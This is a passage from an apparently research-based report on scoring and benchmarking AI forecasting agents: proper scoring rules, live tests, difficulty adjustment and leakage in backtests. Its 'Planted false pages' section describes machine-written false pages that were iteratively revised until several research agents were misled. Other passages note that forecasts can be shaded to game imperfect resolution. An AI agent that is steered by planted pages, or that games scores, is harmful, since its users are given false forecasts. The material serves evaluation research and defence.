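Here nₖ is the number of the N forecasts that fall in bin k, fₖ is the average forecast in the bin, and oₖ is the share of events in the bin that occurred. The best possible score is zero.

A forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing nothing about the subject. Paleka and colleagues imagine a test that asks, for each of 100 cardinals in a conclave, whether he will become pope. A forecaster who gives every cardinal 1% is perfectly calibrated, because exactly one of the 100 events happens. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, one of whom wins, and 0.5% to each of the other 95. This forecast is more useful, but its expected calibration error is about 0.01 instead of zero, because 20% of the events in the 10% bin happened and none in the 0.5% bin did.

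Proper scores correctly rank the informed forecaster above the uniform one. The average Brier score is 0.0099 for the uniform forecast and 0.0085 for the informed one, and the average logarithmic scores are −0.056 and −0.032. The informed forecaster's poor calibration is partly due to the tiny sample. Over many conclaves, the informed forecast would be close to calibrated if one of the five front-runners won about half the time. The uniform forecast would remain perfectly calibrated over any number of conclaves, but it gives no information about which candidate is more likely to become pope.

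The Brier score can be split into parts that show how much of it is due to calibration. If all the forecasts in a bin are equal and b is the share of all events that happened, the average Brier score equals

Σ (nₖ / N)(fₖ − oₖ)² − Σ (nₖ / N)(oₖ − b)² + b(1 − b)

*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) traces this formula to a 1973 paper by Murphy. The first term measures miscalibration, and lower is better. The second measures how well the forecaster separates events that happen from those that don't, and higher is better. Murphy called this resolution, but in forecasting that word now also means settling a question, so FutureSearch's term, refinement, is clearer. The last term depends only on the questions.

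Bench to the Future 2 reports the first two terms for agents that FutureSearch ran on 1,417 past questions. The agents could search only a fixed collection of documents.

| Agent | Brier score | Miscalibration | Refinement |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureSearch's combined agent | 0.119 | 0.002 | 0.081 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.130 | 0.005 | 0.075 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.141 | 0.012 | 0.069 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.152 | 0.010 | 0.056 |
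| Grok 4.20 Beta | 0.165 | 0.003 | 0.039 |

In every row, the Brier score minus miscalibration plus refinement comes to about 0.20, which is what an agent would have scored by giving the overall share of Yes answers every time. Grok was the second-best calibrated of the five but had the worst Brier score, because its forecasts separated the events poorly. Perfect calibration would have improved its score only from 0.165 to 0.162. Gemini was the worst calibrated, yet it scored much better than Grok. Calibration is also easier to fix than refinement. A developer who knows that an agent's 90% forecasts come true 80% of the time can adjust them, but that won't help the agent work out which events are more likely.

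### Rare events and even odds in one average

A forecaster who always gives the correct base rate b has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b). This is 0.25 for events with even odds but only 0.0475 for events that happen 5% of the time, so forecasters can improve on the base-rate score much less for rare events. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a test with 50 questions at even odds and 50 with a 5% base rate. A forecaster who gives each question's base rate scores 0.149.

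Suppose one forecaster learns to predict the rare events perfectly and still answers 50% on the rest. Its score becomes (0.25 + 0) / 2 = 0.125. Another learns nothing about the rare events but improves its average on the even-odds questions from 0.25 to 0.15. Its score becomes (0.15 + 0.0475) / 2 = 0.099. The second forecaster ranks higher, even though only the first can predict the rare events.

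The two gains are nearly equal under the logarithmic score. Perfect foresight of the rare events raises the average by 0.099. The even-odds questions raise it by about 0.108 if the forecaster correctly sorts them into events with an 82% chance and events with an 18% chance, which is one way to reach a Brier score of 0.15. Neither weighting is right for every purpose. A newspaper that wants to call close elections might prefer the Brier score's ranking, but an insurer almost certainly would not.

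The mix of questions affects the score so much that the ForecastBench leaderboard adjusts for question difficulty. A test that doesn't adjust should at least report the score for always forecasting the base rate. Paleka and colleagues recommend publishing the Brier score, the logarithmic score and calibration together, which seems sensible because they evaluate the same forecasts so differently.

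### When the recorded answer is wrong

These arguments all depend on the recorded outcome being correct. Paleka and colleagues cite repeated mistaken or disputed rulings on Polymarket and a study in which an AI search system resolved 1% to 5% of questions incorrectly. Such errors reward forecasters who avoid probabilities near 0 and 1.

If a fraction η of answers are reversed at random, an event with probability q is recorded as a Yes with probability η + (1 − 2η)q. With 5% of answers reversed, an event with a true chance of 1% is recorded as a Yes 5.9% of the time, so a forecast of 5.9% has the best expected score. The score is still proper for predicting the recorded answer, but an honest forecast of the event itself no longer has the best expected score.

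This matters more under the logarithmic score. Reporting the true 1% instead of 5.9% adds 0.0024 to the expected Brier score, about 1% of what a constant 50% forecast scores. It adds 0.057 to the expected logarithmic score, about 8% of the constant forecast's. For the logarithmic score, Paleka and colleagues calculate the best cutoff for a forecaster that keeps all its probabilities at least a fixed distance from 0 and 1. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, that distance is 2η / (1 + 2η), where η is the error rate. At a 5% error rate, a forecaster who knows every true probability should report nothing below 9.1% or above 90.9%. The cutoff improves the average score by less than 1% in this example, but the gain would be larger on a test with many near-certain questions.

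Real errors in settling questions are unlikely to be symmetrical. FutureSearch reports that AI agents find it hard to prove that something did not happen, especially an obscure bureaucratic event, because a search that finds nothing is weak evidence. If the agents settling the questions miss 10% of the events that did occur, a forecaster who thinks an event has a 70% chance will score best on average by reporting 63%. An agent that has learned to make this adjustment from past questions will outscore an equally good forecaster who hasn't, but the adjustment won't help anyone who uses its forecasts to make a decision.

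### Ranges and distributions for numeric answers

Many decisions depend on a quantity, such as next quarter's sales. A single number doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is, so tests ask for a probability distribution or several percentiles. Metaculus has AI systems submit a full distribution on its numeric questions. FutureSearch's *Forecast*, a tool that puts questions to AI agents, asks for percentiles from the 10th to the 90th. The forecaster thinks there is a 10% chance that the true value will fall below the 10th percentile. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also asks for values at fixed percentiles, including the median. Percentiles are easier to state than a full distribution, but a fifth of the probability lies below the 10th or above the 90th, so scoring the whole distribution requires an assumption about how that probability is spread.

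The ranked probability score extends the Brier score to such answers. *Futurex Online*, a set of questions for AI agents from August 2026, includes one about the UK's inflation rate for July, with four possible ranges: 2.4% or lower, 2.5% to 2.8%, 2.9% to 3.2%, and 3.3% or higher. Suppose a forecaster gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Adding these up from the bottom gives a 0.1 chance of a rate no higher than 2.4%, a 0.6 chance of one no higher than 2.8%, and a 0.9 chance of one no higher than 3.2%. If the rate turns out to be 3.0%, the correct answers to these three yes-or-no questions are 0, 0 and 1. The ranked probability score is the average of the three Brier scores:

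(0.1² + 0.6² + 0.1²) / 3 = 0.127

A second forecaster gives 0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.1. Like the first, it gives the correct range a probability of 0.3, but it puts most of the rest in the lowest range instead of the one next to the answer. Its score is (0.5² + 0.6² + 0.1²) / 3 = 0.207. Both forecasters would get the same logarithmic score, which depends only on the probability given to the correct range. Because the ranked probability score is an average of Brier scores, forecasters still get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they actually believe.

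The continuous version replaces the average over a few cutoffs with an integral over all of them. *OpenEstimate* (2025) gives the formula as

∫ (F(x) − 1{x ≥ y})² dx

where F(x) is the forecaster's probability that the quantity is at most x, y is the true value, and the bracketed term is 1 when x is at least y and 0 otherwise. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one number, this is simply the distance from that number to the truth. The result is in the units of the question, so a score in dollars can't be averaged with one in degrees. *OpenEstimate* deals with this by dividing the model's score by the score of a statistical estimate from a small sample, which also shows directly whether the model did better than the sample.

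FutureSearch's latest leaderboard for Bench to the Future 3 covers 2,015 yes-or-no questions and 371 numeric ones (Epoch AI lists a total of 1,907). FutureSearch scores the numeric questions with a normalized ranked probability score and gives each one three times the weight of a yes-or-no question, because numeric forecasts carry more information per question. Numeric questions make up 16% of the set but 36% of the overall weight.

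Claude Opus 5 is the best single model on both kinds of question, scoring 0.116 on yes-or-no questions and 0.128 on numeric ones. The order below it depends on the kind of question. Claude Opus 4.8 beats GPT-6 Astra on yes-or-no questions, 0.130 to 0.137, but loses to it on numeric ones, 0.135 to 0.130. GPT-5.6 Sol finishes ahead of Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 overall, 0.137 to 0.141, but the two would tie at 0.138 if every question counted equally. FutureSearch's own test found no significant difference between those two, so their order depends on how the questions are weighted.

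A simpler option is to ask for one range. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) had 11 models search a collection of news articles and give 90% intervals for 1,000 quantities, so each model's intervals should have contained about 900 of the true values. Every model fell well short, with Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervals containing 79.1%, GPT-5.4's 75.3% and DeepSeek v3.2's 61.5%. The shortfall grew with the size of the quantity. Most models' intervals contained over 80% of the answers between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of those above 100,000.

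Coverage alone would reward very wide ranges, so the benchmark also uses an interval score, which is the width of the range plus a penalty if the answer falls outside it. Lower scores are better. For a 90% interval, the penalty is 20 times the distance by which the range misses. One question asked about the 2025 shortfall in the world's silver supply, which was 117.6 million ounces. A range of 100 to 130 scores 30, its width. A range of 120 to 130 scores worse, at 10 + 20 × 2.4 = 58, even though it only just misses. Qin and Andriushchenko apply the formula to logarithms of the values so that questions with answers in the millions don't outweigh those with single-digit answers.

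Some of the questions may not test forecasting. Of the paper's three printed examples, one asks how much climate finance developed countries agreed to provide by 2035, which negotiators had settled in November 2024. Another asks for the confirmed deaths in the Air India crash of June 2025, although the agents could read news up to August. Both look like knowledge questions that a filter was meant to remove. If there are many more like them, the models' coverage on real forecasts is probably lower than the published figures, because an agent that finds the answer can easily put a range around it.

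### Single answers and error tolerances

In FutureX, a live test that issues questions every week, agents give a single final answer and no probability. *Harnessing Pre-Resolution Signals for Future Prediction Agents* (Wei, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes its four levels. Level 1 has questions with a few options and counts for 10% of the total score. Level 2 has questions with several correct answers and counts for 20%. Levels 3 and 4 are open-ended and count for 30% and 40%, with level 4 reserved for more volatile quantities and events.

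The August 2026 questions show how much the open-ended levels vary. One level 3 question asked for the final euro-area inflation rate for July. Eurostat publishes a preliminary estimate weeks earlier, so an agent could do well by copying it. At level 4, agents had to give Walmart's exact quarterly revenue in millions of dollars, the total runs in a baseball game between the Braves and the Twins, and the English regions with a high mortality signal.

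Hardly anyone could predict Walmart's revenue to the nearest million, so the result depends on how near misses are scored. According to Chen and colleagues, FutureX divides the error on a numeric question by the standard deviation of the quantity over the past week and squares the result. If a stock index had a standard deviation of 40 points that week, a miss of 20 points counts as (20 / 40)² = 0.25. If the standard deviation was 10, the same miss counts as 4. Recent movement is a reasonable guide to how much error to tolerate for prices, but a poor one for figures published once a quarter.

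Scoring other answers means comparing words. Chen and colleagues report that FutureX uses exact matching for single choices and the F1 score for answers with several parts. The F1 score combines the share of the agent's items that are correct with the share of the correct items that the agent found. Suppose the correct regions are London and the South East, and an agent names both but also the North West. Two of its three items are correct and it found both correct regions, so its F1 score is 2 × (2/3 × 1) / (2/3 + 1) = 0.8. To limit disputes over wording, the prompts specify the form of the answer. For example, a prompt about a mixed martial arts fight allows only KO/TKO, Submission, Decision, Draw or No Contest.

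Scores for single answers can't reward an agent for stating its uncertainty honestly, and the best answer depends on the scoring rule. If a quantity has a 60% chance of being 0, a 30% chance of being 1 and a 10% chance of being 10, exact matching favors 0, the most likely value. Squared error favors the average, 1.3, even though the quantity can never have that value. An agent can therefore lose points by giving the most likely value when the score favors the average, or the reverse.

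In the March 2026 week that Wei and colleagues used, GPT-5.4 with a search tool scored 62.1 at level 1, 44.2 at level 3 and 31.6 at level 4. Their own system, Milkyway, which revisits each question several times before the question resolves, scored 71.4, 63.1 and 45.9 at the same levels. Part of the decline comes from the format, since an agent guessing among four options is right a quarter of the time, while one guessing a revenue figure is almost never right.

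Numeric errors can also come mainly from misidentifying the quantity to be predicted. On a similar benchmark, FutureWorld, one question was about migration into the Chinese province of Hebei, and the correct answer was 4.48. The day before the answer came out, runs without Milkyway's stored guidance gave about 27 because they were using a different statistic. Milkyway found the right statistic and answered 5.24. Runs with and without the guidance used the same model and tools, so most of the gap came from identifying the quantity.

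### Agents and simple statistical forecasts

Xu and colleagues observe that researchers typically compare event forecasts with those of people and markets, and numeric forecasts with those of statistical models. Tests of agents often omit the comparison with statistical models. FutureSearch's leaderboard for Bench to the Future 3 lists only agents, and Wei and colleagues compare Milkyway only with other agents. Readers therefore can't tell from these numeric scores whether the agents would beat a formula that extends the recent trend.

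Benchmarks built from time series, which are regular measurements of the same quantity, include this comparison. Many of them use the mean absolute scaled error, which *TFRBench* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) defines as the forecast's average error divided by the average error of a naive rule on the past data. The naive rule repeats the value from one season earlier, such as the same day last week. A result below 1 means the forecast's average error was smaller than the naive rule's on the past data. Ahamed and colleagues found that ordinary language models struggled with numeric forecasts on their ten datasets, particularly in finance.

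*Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports better results on 190 series of search traffic, commodity prices and exchange rates. Language models were given the past 96 values, along with holidays, related series and news, and asked for the next 12. With the naive rule's error set to 1, GPT-4o had an error of 0.643 and Gemini 2.0 Flash 0.650. Both did far better than the naive rule and about as well as TimesFM-2.5, a program trained only on time series and given no text, which had an error of 0.645. Averaging the forecasts of Gemini and TimesFM gave the lowest error, 0.619. Having Gemini write code to revise TimesFM's forecast gave 0.713, worse than either alone.

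Those language models date from 2024, although GPT-5 and other reasoning models showed no clear advantage in a smaller trial. *LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on weather and electricity demand. The models received 14 days of readings and a list of relevant news events that other AI agents had gathered and checked, so the test measures how well a model uses text but not how well it searches. The table shows average errors, in standard deviations, for forecasts three days ahead.

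| Forecaster | Weather, hourly | Weather, daily high and low | Electricity, hourly | Electricity, daily high and low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 (numbers only) | 0.693 | 1.032 | 0.474 | 1.014 |
| TimesFM 3.0 (numbers only) | 0.699 | 1.035 | 0.491 | 1.015 |
| Claude Opus 5, numbers only | 0.808 | 1.016 | 0.484 | 0.926 |
| Claude Opus 5, with news | 0.639 | 0.707 | 0.423 | 0.753 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, with news | 0.780 | 0.769 | 0.486 | 0.815 |
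| Grok 4.20, with news | 1.000 | 0.827 | 0.772 | 1.044 |

On the hourly forecasts, only Claude Opus 5 beat both specialist programs, and only when it had the news. On daily highs and lows, most language models beat the specialists by a wide margin once they had text. This advantage comes from information that the specialists can't read, not from better extrapolation. For weather, some of that information may be professional forecasts reported in the news. Using them would be legitimate, since they were public, but the test would then partly measure the ability to find and copy a good forecast.

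Share prices gave the opposite result. Repeating the last known price beat every language model and both specialist programs, with or without news. Tan and colleagues conclude that predicting exact prices isn't feasible, because traders have already acted on most public information. A numeric test with many questions about share prices will therefore mostly reward agents for repeating the latest price.

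## Tests on events that have not happened yet

A live test collects the agent's answers before the events happen, or before anyone publishes the results, so the agent can't have memorized the outcomes. The tester doesn't have to rely on the developer's stated training cutoff, which Karger and colleagues warn may be inaccurate, partly because later stages of training can add newer information. The tester also doesn't have to trust developers to be honest, when they have a financial interest in their scores.

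The main drawback of these tests is the wait for results. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (2026) puts the delay at days or weeks each time a developer wants to know whether a change to an agent helped. Developers can't reuse the old questions to test the changed agent, because the answers are now public.

The tester can also ask only about events that are still pending. *FutureX* (Zeng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses a one-week window as a compromise between getting results quickly and having enough questions. If agents forecast only the next day's events, results arrive quickly, but there are few questions and luck strongly affects the scores. A 100-day window allows many more questions but delays the scores by three months. The delay has one advantage, because developers can't tune an agent by repeatedly submitting it and watching the score.

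Agents tested at different times also answer different questions, so comparing their scores requires an estimate of how hard each set was.

### One round of ForecastBench

ForecastBench originally issued 1,000 questions every two weeks, half of them about pairs of events. Since its relaunch in 2025, it has issued 500 questions per round. *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds) gives the timetable in days from the deadline.

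| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| −10 | Software draws the questions from a larger bank |
| 0, at 00:00 UTC | The organizers publish the questions |
| 0, at 23:59 UTC | Submissions close |
| 1 | The organizers publish everyone's forecasts |
| 14 | The first forecasts start to resolve |
| 50 | New models enter the leaderboard |

Half of the questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Software generates the other half from regularly updated data, such as share prices, economic statistics, Wikipedia tables and ACLED, a database of political violence and protest. One question from September 2025 was whether the Philippines would have more riots in the 30 days before December 27 than in an average 30-day period of the previous year. The prompt for a software-generated question includes the current value of the data series and an explanation of what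 it measures.

On the main leaderboard, Tournament, the prompt for a market question includes the market price from about ten days before the deadline. Entrants may also use search or any other tool, so they can look up a newer price. A model can score fairly well on market questions by copying the price, so a high score on those questions doesn't by itself show that it can forecast. A second leaderboard, Baseline, gives models neither tools nor prices.

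The organizers collect each forecast once but grade dataset questions repeatedly. Each dataset question has up to eight grading dates over ten years, and the software checks every night which dates have arrived. By day 50, only the first two, at 7 and 30 days, have passed. A model's first ranking is therefore based on short-range forecasts and on market questions that resolved early.

Bastani and colleagues chose 50 days because their analysis showed that reliable estimates take about that long. The rankings still change afterward. Dominus (2026), who independently reanalyzed the leaderboard's public code and data in *The Copier Line*, writes that the organizers' methodology paper found that only about 70% of models keep their place in the top quarter on market questions after 50 days.

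### Adjusting for difficulty

For dataset questions, ForecastBench uses a statistical model called two-way fixed effects, which splits each Brier score into parts:

bᵢⱼ = aᵢ + gⱼ + eᵢⱼ

Here bᵢⱼ is the score of forecaster i on question j, aᵢ is that forecaster's general level of error, gⱼ is the difficulty of the question, and eᵢⱼ is the remainder. Subtracting the estimated difficulty from each score makes it possible to compare forecasters who answered different questions.

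The method depends on overlaps between the sets of questions that forecasters answered. Suppose A beats B by 0.02 on the summer questions and B beats C by 0.01 on the winter ones. The method then estimates that A is 0.03 better than C, although the two never answered the same question. Bastani and colleagues concede that their 2025 comparison between GPT-4.5 and the superforecasters was entirely indirect in this way, because the superforecasters had answered in July 2024 and GPT-4.5 came out the following February. The method also assumes that each forecaster's skill stays constant. But language models get worse as their training data ages, so ForecastBench stops using a model to estimate question difficulty once the model is more than a year past its training cutoff.

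Market questions on the Tournament leaderboard don't need a chain, because the market itself has made a forecast on every one of them. ForecastBench takes the market price on the day of the deadline, m, and counts its Brier score as the question's difficulty. A forecast's adjusted score is then

(f − o)² − (m − o)²

and a negative result means that the forecaster did better than the market. Suppose the market says 0.9 and a forecaster says 0.8. If the event happens, the adjusted score is 0.04 − 0.01 = 0.03. If it doesn't, the score is 0.64 − 0.81 = −0.17.

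It may look odd to call a question hard just because the market happened to be surprised. But the forecaster faced the same surprise, and the subtraction removes it. If the true probability is q, both expected Brier scores contain the term q(1 − q), the part that no forecaster can avoid. It cancels, which leaves

(f − q)² − (m − q)²

In the example, if the market's 0.9 was exactly right, the forecaster's expected adjusted score is 0.01, the square of its distance from 0.9. According to Dominus, the organizers' own reason is that a forecaster should rank above the market only by outperforming it. They use the price on the deadline because Tournament entrants have the tools to find it.

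The adjustment is fair across different sets of questions only if the gap between a forecaster's score and the market's is the same on easy and hard questions. Dominus tested this on 423,396 resolved forecasts and found that the gap changes with difficulty. When the market's Brier score rose by 0.1, the average forecaster's rose by only about 0.067, so the average forecaster looks better on a harder set. In the best-known comparison, however, correcting for the mix of questions that the superforecasters answered changes their adjusted score only slightly, from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

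### How the index fell while the forecasts stayed the same

The leaderboard doesn't show adjusted scores directly. For market questions, it adds a constant to bring them back to the scale of ordinary Brier scores and then converts the sum to the Brier Index:

Index = 100 × (1 − √(A + C))

A is the forecaster's average adjusted score, and C is the average difficulty of the market questions that have resolved. C changes as new questions resolve, which changes every forecaster's index.

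The superforecasters show this clearly because they forecast only once, on July 21, 2024. On the 57 of their market questions that have resolved, their Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so A is −0.0173. Dominus put the published index into the formula and solved for the April value of C.

| | April 9, 2026 | August 10, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted score, A | −0.0173 | −0.0173 |
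| Average difficulty, C | 0.0561 | 0.0769 |
| A + C | 0.0388 | 0.0596 |
| Published index | 80.3 | 75.6 |

The index fell by 4.7 points in four months because the market did worse on the questions that had resolved in the meantime. The superforecasters' forecasts were the same in August as in April.

The organizers' documents support most of this account. Bastani and colleagues confirm that market Brier scores set the difficulty of market questions, and Kučinskas and colleagues give the formula for the index and confirm that it uses adjusted scores. Neither post explains the constant, so the evidence for it comes from the leaderboard's code and data. Dominus averaged the difficulties in the organizers' daily file and got 0.0769, and working backward from the published index gave 0.0768. The match is close enough to leave little doubt about the mechanism.

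Changes in the constant C can also make progress look smaller than it is. In April, Good Judgment reported that the AI system closest to the superforecasters had an index of 75.8 on market questions. In August the leading AI system had 76.6, an apparent gain of less than a point. With August's value of C, the April system would have scored about 71.8, so the real gain was nearly five points. Indexes from the same day are still comparable because they all use the same constant, but the adjusted score is safer for comparisons across dates. Anyone using the leaderboard's historical file also has to account for a change on March 4, 2026, when its columns switched from Brier scores to the Brier Index but kept the same names.

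### FutureX

FutureX takes most of its questions from websites that regularly publish new figures or rankings. Zeng and colleagues, most of whom work at ByteDance, started with 2,008 sites and kept 195. They wrote question templates for these sites, such as "What will be the highest point of {stock} on {date}?", and software fills in the blanks. In one week of July 2025, this produced 498 open-ended questions. Prediction markets supplied another 487 candidates, of which 36 remained after the researchers filtered out harmful questions, subjective questions and most yes-or-no questions, which they considered too easy to guess.

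The questions have four levels of difficulty, weighted 10, 20, 30 and 40%, and range from choosing among a few options to predicting volatile quantities. A level 1 question might ask whether the price of the cryptocurrency Ethereum will go up or down on a given day. The researchers make some market questions harder by adding unrelated options to the list of answers. Level 3 includes slow-moving film-ratings charts, and level 4 includes the value of one day's purchases through the trading link between the Shanghai and Hong Kong stock exchanges.

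Open-ended questions carry 70% of the weight in the overall score, partly because some models without search matched or beat agents with search on the first two levels in the first results, from July and August 2025. Scoring on the open-ended questions is strict. A numeric answer gets no credit if it misses by more than one standard deviation of the past week's values. A ranking gets full marks if every item is in the right place, and otherwise at most 80%, depending on how many of the right items it names.

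At first FutureX ran every day and gave each model up to 30 minutes per question. By March 2026, according to Wei and colleagues, it ran in weekly rounds with submissions on Wednesdays, and their results cover only the questions that had resolved. An agent that crashes or refuses to answer can't make its forecast later, because newer information would be available by then. Zeng and colleagues therefore compare agents on slightly different sets of questions. To check whether this mattered, they randomly deleted up to 20% of a week's forecasts and found that the scores became only slightly noisier. But agents don't fail at random, and random deletion can't reveal the bias that this causes. For example, an agent that times out mostly on hard questions would get a better average than it deserves.

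### Planted false pages

An agent in a live test reads the open web, where anyone can publish something false while the test is running. Zeng and colleagues tried this on four commercial research agents in July 2025, separately from the scored benchmark. They made up five scenarios, each with an unlikely outcome. In one, a false page was meant to persuade the agent that the Shanghai Sharks, a Chinese team, would win the 2026 championship of the NBA, the North American basketball league. In another, the unlikely outcome was that the least favored candidate on Polymarket would come second in New York's mayoral election.

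Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote each page, and the researchers put it online. If an agent wasn't fooled, the researchers gave its answer to Gemini, which worked out why the page had failed and rewrote it. The agents built on OpenAI's o3, ByteDance's Seed 1.6 and Alibaba's Qwen3 were misled in all five scenarios, even though they also read other sources. Google's agent, built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, was never misled and refused to cite the pages.

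This is good evidence that a false page can change a forecast once an agent reads it, but much weaker evidence of how often that would happen in practice. The pages were too new to appear in search results, so the researchers put the link in the prompt and described it as breaking news. An agent may reasonably give extra weight to a source that its user recommends. The researchers also kept rewriting the pages until the forecasts changed, and five scenarios are too few to estimate a rate. A better test of how exposed a live benchmark is to false pages would leave the agents to find the pages themselves.

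### FutureEval

FutureEval has a leaderboard of models that all run with the same simple prompt. It also has tournaments for bots, Metaculus's term for agents that outside developers build. Some questions come from the main Metaculus site, and staff write others for the tournaments.

In the spring 2026 tournament, Metaculus released one question every two hours, day and night, and closed it after an hour and a half. Of the 327 questions between January and April, 56% were yes-or-no, 31% numeric and 13% multiple-choice. Ten professional forecasters also answered 100 of them. They had three days for each question, and the bots answered during the last hour and a half of those three days, so both sides could use nearly the same news. Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts so that the bots couldn't copy them.

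Metaculus deals with difficulty by comparing forecasters on the same question. If an event happens, one forecaster's head-to-head score against another is

100 × ln(p₁ / p₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities they gave it. A bot that said 0.8 against a professional's 0.6 gets about 29 points, and the professional loses the same amount. The tournament ranking uses a similar score against all the other entrants. Since those scores add up to zero on each question, a bot that never changes will slip as its competitors improve, and an average of 15 points in one season may not represent the same skill as 15 in the next.

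The model leaderboard runs for years, so it needs a steadier scale. It combines head-to-head results into a skill score and fixes GPT-4o's score at zero. Metaculus counts only the forecasts a model makes within a year of its first one, because models do worse as their training data ages. In one version of the leaderboard, Claude Opus 5 was the best model with 15.9, just ahead of Claude Fable 5 with 15.6.

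Metaculus also runs MiniBench, a two-week tournament of about 60 questions, for developers who can't wait a whole season. Software writes and resolves the questions, and Metaculus expects the results to be somewhat noisier than those of the season-long tournament.

### What can still go wrong

A live test protects against leaks only if every answer arrives before the outcome is known. FutureX tested the same agents on 30 questions before the events and again a week after they had resolved. Grok-4 did far better than the others the second time, while several agents built on an open-source framework improved little or got worse. Late answers therefore help the best searchers most, and could change the ranking as well as the scores. FutureEval leaves the least room for late answers because its window is short. ForecastBench draws its questions ten days before the deadline, so if an event happens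 in that time, an agent can search for the outcome instead of forecasting it.

Other questions are nearly settled from the start. Dominus found that half of ForecastBench's market questions had a price within 0.05 of 0 or 1. The Brier score hardly penalizes small errors near 0 and 1, so these questions do little to separate good forecasters from fair ones. For this reason, FutureX drops rankings that hardly ever change, such as the highest-grossing films of all time.

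A question can fail to resolve after everyone has answered it. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring tournament, about 9%. It also had to change the format of some numeric questions. One was about how many aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month, and the form accepted fractions. Some developers had their bots put all the probability on whole numbers, which raised their scores without the bots knowing any more about Airbus. People had to draw their forecasts by hand on a screen and couldn't easily do the same. Metaculus's software also rejects numeric forecasts that put almost no probability within the allowed range, so bots avoid the penalty for their worst answers.

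Large question counts can also give a false impression of precision, because many questions depend on the same events. Of the 498 open-ended questions in FutureX's week, 427 came from 61 templates used on seven consecutive days. If the errors on questions from the same template have a correlation of ρ, then n questions in groups of m carry about as much information as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, which is only a guess, the 427 questions would be worth about 107. The eight dates of a ForecastBench dataset question overlap in the same way. Metaculus gives less weight to some questions whose outcomes are likely to be related.

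Even without this problem, the number of questions is often small. The superforecasters' overall ForecastBench score gives their 57 resolved market questions the same total weight as their 521 dataset questions. In FutureEval's spring tournament, the top ten bots had average scores between 13.2 and 18.9, with 95% confidence intervals about 8.5 points wide, so nearly 300 questions were not enough to establish which bot was best.

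## How later information enters tests on past events

Backtests are faster than live tests because their questions have already resolved. Agents built months apart can also answer the same questions, so their scores are directly comparable.

Backtesting is standard practice in finance. An analyst who thinks that companies worth less than ten times their annual earnings are underpriced can use old share prices to work out what buying them would have earned. FutureSearch's *Backtesting with LLMs* points out that nobody tests human traders this way, because a trader can't forget how the Brexit referendum turned out. A language model can't forget on request either, but its training stops at some date. FutureSearch gives July 2025 as the training cutoff of Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Even after New York's November 2025 mayoral election, developers could therefore test that model by asking whether Zohran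 Mamdani would win, as long as they controlled what it could look up.

FutureSearch puts the usable period at only a few months, because testing on events from a year ago or more requires an older, weaker model. Paleka and colleagues add that it is shrinking, because developers now release models sooner after the training cutoff and replace them faster. This leaves fewer questions, all with short horizons.

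The more serious problem is leakage, where information from after the forecast date reaches the agent or shapes the question.

### Outcomes in the training data

On July 28, 2020, Kodak announced a $765 million government loan to make ingredients for COVID-19 drugs. Its shares rose by as much as 318% during the next day's trading. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) gave Meta's Llama 3.3 only the company's name, its stock symbol and the date of July 29, and asked whether the shares had gone up or down. The model gave "up" a probability of about 0.9999. A correct forecast from the model in a backtest that included the loan announcement would therefore not have been evidence of good judgment.

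The researchers asked the same question about many companies and dates. The model often gave a definite answer for dates within its training period, but almost always chose "unknown" for dates after its cutoff of December 2023. They then had it predict the next day's share prices from news headlines. Within the training period, its predictions were about 32% more strongly related to actual returns when its recall was one standard deviation higher. In 2024, after the cutoff, recall made no significant difference.

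Sarkar and Vafa (2024), in *Lookahead Bias in Pretrained Language Models*, tested for leakage more directly, by looking for predictions that nobody could have made at the time. They gave Llama 2, an older Meta model, the openings of 1,000 earnings calls, in which executives present results to investors, from September to November 2019. For each call, they told the model to predict the company's risks for 2020 using only information available up to the call. "COVID-19" appeared in 6.8% of the answers, although the term did not exist when the calls took place. Without the instruction to use only earlier information, it appeared in 12.2%.

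The model also leaked information in less obvious ways. "Pandemic" or "disease outbreak" appeared in 8.0% of its answers about 2020, compared with 2.2% of its answers about 2019, which were based on calls from 2018. When the researchers added "supply chain" to the search terms, the figures were 26.6% for 2020 and 19.7% for 2019. A warning about supply chains in 2020 looks like good foresight, but a reader can't tell whether the model reasoned its way to it or remembered what happened.

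Sarkar and Vafa's other test used 732 races for the US House of Representatives between 2014 and 2022. The model read biographies of the two leading candidates and picked the more likely winner. In races with margins of 0.5% to 2%, it was right 70% to 80% of the time, although researchers commonly treat very close elections as unpredictable. Some of that accuracy may have come from the prompt instead of the training data, if Ballotpedia, the website that supplied the biographies, had updated them after the elections. These tests can detect leakage but can't rule it out, because a model that never mentions COVID-19 may still have learned which companies did well in 2020.

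Even a faint memory can distort a score. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, describe leakage as a pull from the honest forecast toward the outcome:

P = (1 − w)h + wo

Suppose later information moves a model's forecast from h to h + w(o − h), where h is the forecast the model would have made without that information, o is the outcome, and w is the strength of the pull, from 0 to 1. The pull shrinks the error by a factor of 1 − w, so the Brier score falls by a fraction w(2 − w). For example, if h is 0.4 and the event happened, the score without later information is 0.36. A memory that moves the forecast halfway to the truth, to 0.7, reduces the score to 0.09, which is three-quarters of the improvement that knowing the answer would give. The formula assumes that later information never moves the forecast away from the outcome. It implies that leakage helps most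 on surprising events that the training data covered well, because the forecast would otherwise have been far off.

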